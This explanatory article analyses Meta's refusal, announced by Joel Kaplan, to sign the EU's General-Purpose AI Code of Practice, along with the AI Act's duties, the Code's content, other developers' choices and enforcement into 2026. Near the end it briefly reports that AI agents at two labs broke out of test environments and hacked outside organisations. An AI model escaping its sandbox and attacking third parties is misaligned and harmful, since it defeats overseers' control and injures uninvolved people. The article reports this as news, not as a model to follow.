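# Joel Kaplan and Meta's refusal to sign the EU AI Code of Practice

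## Joel Kaplan, Meta and the EU rules for AI models

Joel Kaplan is the chief global affairs officer of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops the Llama and Muse AI models. On 18 July 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The legal duties the Code covers began to apply on 2 August.

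Most other large Western developers signed the Code. Meta said it refused because the Code went far beyond the AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Signing is one voluntary way of proving compliance with the Act, so Kaplan's refusal did not change Meta's legal obligations.

### From Clegg to Kaplan

Kaplan came to technology policy from law and Republican politics. According to *Joel Kaplan*, Meta's official profile of him, he served four years as a Marine Corps artillery officer, earned a law degree at Harvard and clerked for Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia. He then worked in George W. Bush's White House and rose to deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. From 2006 to 2009 he was deputy chief of staff for policy. Facebook hired him in 2011 to run its Washington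 office and put him in charge of public policy worldwide in 2014.

That work involved Europe long before the EU drafted rules for AI models. In *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, published by the news site Axios, Allen (2026) credits Kaplan with protecting Meta's personalised-advertising business from regulators around the world, "starting in Europe". Allen drew on Kaplan's associates and a statement from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, so his account is friendly. In *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta*, Newton (2026) instead emphasises Kaplan's leading role in pushing the company to the right.

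In January 2025, less than three weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta chose Kaplan to succeed Nick Clegg as head of global affairs. Clegg had been a member of the European Parliament and later Britain's deputy prime minister. Reporters saw the change as an attempt to improve Meta's relations with Trump, and Allen writes that Kaplan did help the company build a strong relationship with the incoming administration.

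Clegg spoke about regulation in a more conciliatory tone than Kaplan. He was not an alarmist about AI, and told the BBC in July 2023 that the hype had run somewhat ahead of the technology, but he presented Meta as a company that wanted to work things out with governments. When he announced on 6 February 2024 that Meta would label AI-generated images on its platforms, he promised to keep collaborating with other companies and to stay in dialogue with governments and civil society. Kaplan has been blunter about Europe. On 23 April 2025, after the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Meta under a competition law for large platforms, he accused the Commission of trying to handicap successful American businesses. Three months later, he wrote in the LinkedIn post that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

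Meta was already objecting to EU rules before Clegg left. In July 2024 the company said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. That September Zuckerberg and other executives signed an open letter, organised by Meta, warning that inconsistent regulation was making Europe fall behind. The letter was mainly about data protection and the use of Europeans' data for training, but Kaplan later made much the same complaint about the Code. Under Kaplan the company became more willing to reject an EU instrument outright, and began to treat European regulation as a dispute between Europe and the United States, with a sympathetic government in Washington. Clegg left before the drafters finished the Code, so there is no way to know whether he would have signed it.

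Kaplan may leave Meta before the dispute is settled. On 20 October 2026 Allen reported that Kaplan would leave in 2027, after the US midterm elections and a handover period. Meta is dividing his job. Dina Powell McCormick, the company's president and vice chairman, takes on external affairs in addition to co-heading Meta Compute, its programme for building AI infrastructure. C.J. Mahoney, chief legal officer since January 2026, takes on policy responsibilities. Under the new arrangement, Brian Rice, a former aide to the Democrat John Kerry, heads US government affairs, and Tucker Bounds, a former spokesman for the Republican John McCain, heads communications and public affairs. Allen presents this as a bipartisan team. Mahoney's background is probably the most relevant to the dispute with Brussels, since he was a trade official under Trump and later general counsel of Microsoft, which signed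 the Code.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers AI systems, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models that such systems can run on. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Commission's working test for such a model is whether its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and whether it can generate language, or images or video from text.

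The duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions, which cover companies based outside the EU and models supplied free of charge in the course of business. This matters to Meta, an American company that has offered its Llama models as free downloads.

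The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists the duties common to all providers. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. It must give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own obligations. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

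Open-source developers need not prepare either set of documentation if their licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its parameters along with information on its architecture and use. They must still meet the requirements for the copyright policy and the training summary. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, does not automatically qualify for the exemption, because its licence must also grant these freedoms. Llama's licences have carried conditions, such as requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and it is doubtful that such a licence qualifies.

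The licence makes little difference for Meta's largest models, because the open-source exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such harm can spread through the many products built on one model. Nobody can measure this risk directly before release, so the legislators used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a hundred times the Commission's working threshold for a general-purpose model.

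Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A common estimate of training compute gives the same figure. It counts six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text, and the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the compute threshold, or after learning that it will. The provider can challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold as training methods and hardware change.

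*Article 55* places additional duties on providers of models in this class. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

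### How the Code came about

These obligations are general. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risk but doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that carries more legal weight. Providers who follow neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta chose this route in July 2025 when it refused to sign the code.

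The Code has modest legal effect even for signatories. A company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but a company that follows the Code gets no such presumption. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. They wrote in its recitals that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve one formally. The Commission still had that power when Kaplan refused. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, noted that the Commission could use it to give the Code "general validity" across the EU.

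Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code in a process that began in July 2024. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and national governments sent in over 1,600 written submissions and gave feedback at 40 workshops. Three drafts failed to satisfy the participants, and the drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the fourth and final version on 10 July with *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), three weeks before companies' duties began.

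Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that industry groups found the delayed text too restrictive, while civil society organisations and safety advocates thought the experts had conceded too much to technology companies. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said model providers had won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He and four other members also protested that late changes had removed public-transparency provisions and weakened those on risk assessment. They complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. If Meta was among those providers, Kaplan had more than the eight days between publication and his post to consider the text.

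The finished Code has 40 measures in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern Article 53 of the Act and apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation, and the Copyright chapter turns the duty to have a copyright policy into specific commitments, for example on how web crawlers should treat opt-outs. The Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55 and applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. A provider can sign one chapter and prove compliance with its remaining duties by other means, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows in the case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

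Kaplan announced the refusal before the Code had official backing. The AI Office and the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, published their assessment on 1 August 2025 and found the Code adequate. A separate code on the transparency of AI-generated content followed in 2026. It covers the marking and labelling of such content under Article 50 of the Act, and Meta signed it.

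### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus delayed some of the AI Act, but not the duties of model providers. The amended text gives these dates:

| Date | What applies | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for models new to the EU market | No |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | No |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | No |
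| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main requirements for high-risk AI systems, in two groups | Yes, postponed |

The legislators justified the postponement by citing late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist. Both problems concerned high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants or acts as a safety component in a regulated product. The amended articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keep the dates set in 2024 for general-purpose models.

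For the first year, providers had binding duties, but the Commission could not fine them for a breach, demand information or evaluate a model until August 2026. Meta's refusal to sign therefore carried little immediate legal risk, which may have made the decision easier than it would have been a year later.

Meta also benefits from the transitional rule for older models. Llama 3.1 and the first Llama 4 models came out before the cut-off, the latter in April 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to bring into line any of them it had already placed on the EU market. Newer models, such as Muse Wonder, which Allen describes as Meta's first frontier model, must comply from the day Meta first makes them available in the EU.

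## Kaplan's objections to the Code, and how they hold up

On 4 February 2025, five months before he refused to sign the Code, Kaplan criticised the second of its three drafts in an interview at Meta's EU Innovation Day in Brussels. *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* (Nover) quotes his complaint that it imposed "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements" on developers. *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet) reports that he also objected to "even more rules that go beyond the AI Act" and said Meta would not sign the draft as it stood. *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports his complaint that the Code put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models.

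Kaplan's underlying argument was about growth. He told the audience that an open approach to AI would help Europe compete, and that if Europe and the United States failed to work together, "the only winner will be China". European companies gain a great deal from powerful models that they can download and adapt, so on this view Europe harms itself when it discourages developers from offering them. Kaplan also saw no reason for a drafting group to add to the obligations that legislators had already settled after long negotiations.

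Kaplan repeated the argument in a LinkedIn post on 18 July. As Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he wrote that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that this overreach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and "stunt" European companies that wanted to build on them. The fuller text of the post on TipRanks also cites a letter in which 44 large European businesses asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act.

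### The objections behind the post

Kaplan named no provision of the Code. Meta's German subsidiary, Facebook Germany, was almost as general in *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025), an entry it filed in the German parliament's lobbying register that September. The entry argues for revising and harmonising the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the transparency templates.

CCIA Europe, a trade association that counts Meta among its members, made the most specific objections to the final text. Its statement *AI Act* (2025), issued the day the Code appeared, criticised the safety chapter's rules on external evaluation as disproportionate. It also listed three faults in the copyright chapter: the complaints procedure for rightsholders, "specific requirements for search engines", and a vague process for developing new ways to opt out of AI training. It named no faults in the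 Transparency chapter, which Meta could have signed without the others.

Two anonymous papers in the same German register give more detail, though nothing ties either to Meta. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper on the second draft, objected to compulsory third-party risk assessments, checks on the origin of purchased datasets, and disclosures that might reveal trade secrets. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, apparently by a model provider, asked the drafters to make external testing optional, drop the reporting of "near misses", and remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every provider must assess.

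The drafters accepted part of this criticism. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators criticized in the industry paper. It also weakened the checks on purchased data, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* describes, and the final version has none. The commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version. The text that Kaplan rejected in July was therefore less demanding in several respects than the one he had called unworkable in February, though it still covered external evaluation and harmful manipulation.

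### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The Commission's official position is that the Code does not go beyond the AI Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Commission's description of the Code as guidance that helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This is correct in the narrow sense that the Code binds only companies that choose to sign it. But Kaplan's claim was about the Code's content, and whether that content goes beyond the Act varies by measure.

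| Measure in the Code | Nearest requirement in the Act | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and follow a written copyright policy | A policy to comply with EU copyright law | Restates |
| Respect paywalls and similar barriers when crawling | Compliance with copyright law, which already protects them | Restates |
| Obey robots.txt and other accepted opt-out signals | Identify and respect opt-outs | Specifies |
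| Use safeguards against infringing outputs | Compliance with copyright law in general | Specifies |
| Keep crawlers off officially recognised piracy sites | None by name | Adds |
| Handle rightsholders' complaints | None | Adds |
| Meet listed security objectives | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Specifies |
| Report incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report "without undue delay" | Specifies |
| Use independent external evaluators by default | State-of-the-art evaluation | Adds |
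| Send the AI Office a risk report by release | Documentation on request | Adds |

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) builds on Article 53(1)(c), which requires a copyright policy that respects rightsholders' opt-outs. Signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that automated visitors should leave alone. They also promise to honour other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that rightsholders widely use. One would expect a code to supply this kind of technical detail.

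The rule on piracy sites is harder to classify. Signatories must keep their crawlers away from websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that the Code envisages publishing lists of these sites on an EU website. The Act does not require developers to avoid such sites, but the copyright exception for text and data mining covers only works to which the miner has lawful access, so a developer that crawled a known piracy site would already have a weak claim to the exception. The Code adds a blanket ban in place of a case-by-case legal judgement.

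Signatories commit to technical safeguards that stop a model's outputs from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, and to terms of use that prohibit infringement. Developers of open-source models need only warn users in the documentation. The safeguards apply even when another company has built the model into its own product, which may explain some of the industry's unease. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the Code's third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright" but thought it sensible to stop models from directly reproducing protected works and to keep pirated content out of training.

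CCIA Europe was right that the complaints procedure has no basis in the wording of the Act, but the burden is modest. A signatory must name a contact, accept substantiated complaints online and deal with them within a reasonable time, and it can dismiss those that are manifestly unfounded. CCIA Europe's objection about search engines was weaker, because the chapter only *encourages* companies that run a search engine to ensure that websites don't disappear from search results because they opted out of AI training.

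Rightsholders made the opposite complaint. A statement published by STM, an association of academic publishers, argued that the third draft undercut the Act and required too little of developers to help authors enforce their rights. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the draft's opt-out measures covered only data gathered by crawling the web. The final text keeps that limit, although Article 53(1)(c) contains none, so the Code requires less than the Act does for data that a developer buys or receives from others.

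The safety chapter gives Kaplan better evidence. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who does the testing. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows for this "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. They can also skip it if they search early and find nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

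*Key Considerations* argued that recital 114 lets the provider choose between internal and external testing, and that few outside experts can yet do this work. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* had already noted, at the first draft, that the Act did not provide for such external tests. The drafters could answer that "as appropriate" allows for external testing where the stakes are highest, and that a recital only guides interpretation. That is a fair defence of the policy, but the Code still turns one of two options into the default. After release, the chapter also requires signatories to give outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days.

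Security and incident reporting are different because the Code puts numbers on general duties there. Developers must be able to resist outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A signatory may replace any listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. The first incident report is due within two days if a model contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The two-, ten- and fifteen-day limits also appear in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, so the Code's idea of prompt reporting comes largely from the legislators.

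CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". Exceeding industry practice does not necessarily mean exceeding the Act, since legislators may require more than companies already do. Under Article 56, codes should cover *at least* the statutory duties, which leaves room for additions. Kaplan was right that the Code adds to the Act, most clearly on external evaluation, researcher access and complaints, but his "far beyond" is an exaggeration because the Code mostly spells out duties Meta already had.

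### How much legal uncertainty

Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Both chapters state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) concludes that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". That conclusion is compatible with the European Commission's promise, which is only that signatories will have *more* certainty than companies that use other methods.

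Some of the doubt comes from the Code's own wording. Signatories promise "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. That standard changes every few months. Signatories also agree to interpret their commitments in light of the purpose of reducing systemic risk, which makes it harder for them to argue for a narrow reading later.

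The opt-out rules best support Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty. Companies that signed in August 2025 promised to respect "appropriate" opt-out protocols beyond robots.txt, although there was no settled list of them. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission was still consulting on the list in December. Following the copyright chapter also doesn't protect a company from a copyright claim, since national courts and the EU's Court of Justice decide what the law permits.

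Refusing to sign removes little of this uncertainty. The same copyright law applies to Meta either way, and Article 55 itself uses the terms "state of the art" and "adequate". A company that does not sign must also persuade the Commission that its methods are good enough, without an agreed text to cite.

On the day of Kaplan's post, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that explained what it would expect of companies that did not sign the Code. They should report their measures to the AI Office and show how these meet the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" against the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can expect the AI Office to concentrate on whether they keep their commitments, and the Commission may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. The gap analysis gives Kaplan's argument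 some support, because it makes the Code a reference point even for companies that reject it. A company that objects to the Code for adding to the Act's requirements may have to explain why it has not adopted those additions.

The guidelines, whose absence CCIA Europe had complained about eight days earlier, did settle several other questions. They explain when a developer must report a planned model, treat later versions by the same developer as one model for legal purposes, and set out which licences count as open source. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

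They also bear on Kaplan's third claim, that the Code would harm European companies that build on other developers' models. A company that adapts a model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the systemic-risk threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little further on its own data, uses far less. The damage Kaplan predicted would have to come indirectly, through developers delaying models or keeping them out of Europe, and his post gave no evidence for it.

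### Releasing the weights of a large model

To judge Kaplan's complaint about open-source models, suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and then publish its weights (its trained parameters).

The developer estimates the computing power before training starts and, since the figure exceeds the threshold, notifies the Commission within two weeks. Under the safety chapter, it then has four weeks to adopt a safety framework, which must in any case be ready two weeks before release. For each major risk, the framework defines measurable levels of capability and the protections each level requires. The developer chooses these levels and has to justify them. During training, it runs lighter tests at set points and protects the weights against theft.

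The chapter requires a full assessment before release, covering four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Evaluators must match the skills of likely misusers. If the weights are downloadable, those skills include fine-tuning, which can remove a model's trained refusals. Outside evaluators also test the model. The developer adds a safety margin and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. As one precaution, the chapter suggests withholding the weights at first and offering the model through a controlled interface. The AI Office normally receives the report on all this by the day of release.

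The security duties end once the weights are public, because theft is no longer a risk. The duties to monitor the model and report incidents continue but become much harder to carry out. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for patterns of misuse, block an account or correct a fault for every user at once. It cannot do this for a copy on someone else's computer, where the user can also remove the safeguards. The chapter lists ways to monitor without such control, including user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware. The deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, and it may never learn this about a copy it does not run.

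One of the chapter's remedies hardly works once a model's weights are published. Signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks become unacceptable. A developer can take down its own download page but cannot retrieve the copies. Recalling published weights can reasonably be called "technically infeasible", so a developer must get the decision right before publishing them. This difficulty comes from the method of release, though, and would exist without the Code, since Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from a model's use.

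There is a serious case for accepting some of this risk. Companies can run open-weight models on their own machines, keep sensitive data in-house and avoid dependence on one supplier. Researchers can examine the models without asking permission. The Act relaxes its documentation rules for open-source models on the grounds that they can support research, innovation and growth. Requiring strong assurance before release may burden open developers more than competitors who can fix mistakes later. Smaller developers were also worried. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code's third draft would "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". But it also criticised the draft for reducing transparency requirements, which was not Meta's complaint.

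Kaplan's reference to "Western" models implied that the Code would favour China. The Act applies the same rules to Chinese and American developers that offer models in the EU. But the Commission probably has less leverage over a company with little business in Europe, so the objection has some merit.

### Whether the argument fits Meta

Llama almost certainly did not meet the EU's definition of open source. The guidelines do not name Llama, but their examples of disqualifying licence terms include a limit on monthly users, like the one in Llama's licences. Llama 4's acceptable use policy also withheld the licence for its multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's concern for European businesses. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions for safety, but neither of these terms looks like a safety restriction.

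Meta could still argue that openness is a matter of degree, and that Llama gave most users nearly everything an open-source model would. That is a fair point about Llama's usefulness, but its licence still falls outside the legal exemption. Meta's largest models could not have used the exemption anyway.

Since April 2026 Meta's leading models have come from the Muse family, and Kaplan's open-source objection applies to some of them more than others. Wilson (2026), in *Meta pushes for looser AI rules as it launches smaller, customizable model*, reports that in August 2026 the company released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Meta also confirmed that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Neither announcement covered Muse Wonder, the frontier model that Allen described in October. If Meta offers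 Muse Wonder only through its own services, it can monitor, correct and withdraw the model as any closed developer can, and the objection does not apply to it.

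## Why other developers signed, and what refusal has meant for Meta

Other developers shared some of Kaplan's complaints and signed the Code anyway. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned that the AI Act and the Code "risk slowing" the development and use of AI in Europe. Google was more specific than Kaplan and was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Yet it signed the whole Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), and said it would work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate.

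The French developer Mistral committed first. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, a day after the Code came out. Mistral was among the European companies that had just asked for a two-year pause in the Act, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Snubs EU AI Code, Microsoft Set to Sign*. It evidently wanted a recognised way to meet the rules even though it also wanted them delayed.

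OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is as much about business as about safety. EU countries were among OpenAI's largest markets, and the company used the announcement to launch a European programme of data centres, school projects and partnerships with governments. It complained that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe. On safety, it argued that the Code reinforced its existing practices, such as publishing "system cards" that describe a model's limits and the risks OpenAI had tested for.

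Anthropic gave a similar reason but was more enthusiastic about the rules. It said the Code's mandatory safety frameworks built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Anthropic had revised that policy several times and wanted regulators to stay equally flexible, because the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code names.

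Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on the day of Kaplan's post that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. He also welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*).

These are corporate announcements, and each company had an interest in sounding cooperative. But the announcements suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic expected signing to involve fairly little extra work, since they already published much of what the safety chapter requires. Google's statement suggests that a company could expect more influence over the Code as a signatory than as an outside critic.

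### Partial signature and absence

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes its complaint that the copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach" and that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". This is awkward for Kaplan's argument, because the safety chapter adds the most to the Act and xAI accepted it while objecting to much of the rest.

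Meta could have made a similar choice. MLex noted that Kaplan announced the refusal after the Commission had made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters. Kaplan never explained why Meta rejected all three chapters instead of only some, but the decision suggests that it objected to the Code as a whole more than to particular measures.

The European Commission's list showed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI. News reports had counted 26 on 1 August 2025. The companies that dropped off were small, and a few others have joined, including Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. Amazon, IBM and Cohere are also on the list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other large Chinese developers are not, and neither are Apple and Nvidia, which both train their own models. But a company may be absent without having refused to sign, and Meta appears to be the only large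 Western developer that has publicly rejected the whole Code.

Meta's reluctance to sign voluntary EU commitments predates Kaplan's promotion. In September 2024, while Clegg still ran its global affairs, the company declined to join the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to apply parts of the Act early. Apple and X also declined, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, while Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among about 100 companies that signed.

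### What changes for a company that does not sign

A company that refuses to sign first sends the AI Office the report, described earlier, on its own measures. The European Commission accepts these reports through the same channel signatories use for their safety frameworks.

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing the Code, companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and access because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Office will typically need more detail from them, including about changes made at any point in a model's life. After Kaplan's post, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Bloomberg that companies outside the Code "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*.

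Meta also gave up some smaller advantages. The AI Office promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments just for needing time to implement them all. Signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently, and the Commission will send them proposed updates to the Code for consideration. Meta therefore has less say over the Code, which the AI Office may use to judge Meta's measures.

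Finally, Meta has no Code commitments for the Commission to weigh when setting a fine, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor. Meta could still earn some credit later, because the Commission must also consider commitments that a provider offers in formal talks about a systemic risk. Meta can also sign the Code later, since it has no deadline for signing.

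### The Commission's powers and Meta's exposure

These disadvantages mattered little until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models. It can now demand documents and information, and require access to a model to evaluate it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the Commission makes any of these requests.

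The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model complies. Engadget's figure of 7% is the maximum for AI practices that the Act prohibits and does not apply to the duties of model providers.

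Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so the maximum fine that could be imposed in 2026 is about $6 billion. The maximum depends on revenue in the preceding financial year, so for a decision in 2027 it would be based on Meta's 2026 revenue. Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, up 33% on the year before, according to PPC Land (2026). If revenue grew at that rate all year, it would reach about $267 billion and the maximum fine would rise to about $8 billion. Any fine would have to be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase it.

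No report of action against Meta under these rules had appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code. Over the summer, AI agents at the two companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. In October the Commission asked both companies about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each had made to its safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

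*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act on incidents during testing.

Companies that signed have still faced inquiries, and Meta has not yet faced any visible extra scrutiny for refusing. This is weak evidence about how the Commission treats companies outside the Code, because the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic over specific incidents and may also have sent Meta questions that neither side has made public.

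Meta's known disputes with the Commission in 2026 fell under other laws. In July the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook were addictive by design, in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Κωστάκη (2026) reported in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* that by 30 November the Commission was ready to accept commitments from Meta in an investigation under that law.

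### Reactions to the refusal

The Commission responded to Kaplan mainly by pointing out that the Act would apply to Meta whether or not it signed. The US administration took a view closer to Meta's. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence against that charge, although the prospect of lighter scrutiny and smaller fines for signatories did put some pressure on companies.

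In November 2026 three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined their open letter, as did the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims, for example on computing power and test results. Companies that signed the Code also make such declarations, but the AI Office would probably find it harder to check a company that designs its own way of complying.

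### What Meta has made public

Outsiders can judge only part of Meta's alternative to the code, because only one of the documents that Article 53 requires, the training summary, has to be public. A non-signatory can also keep its report to the AI Office private.

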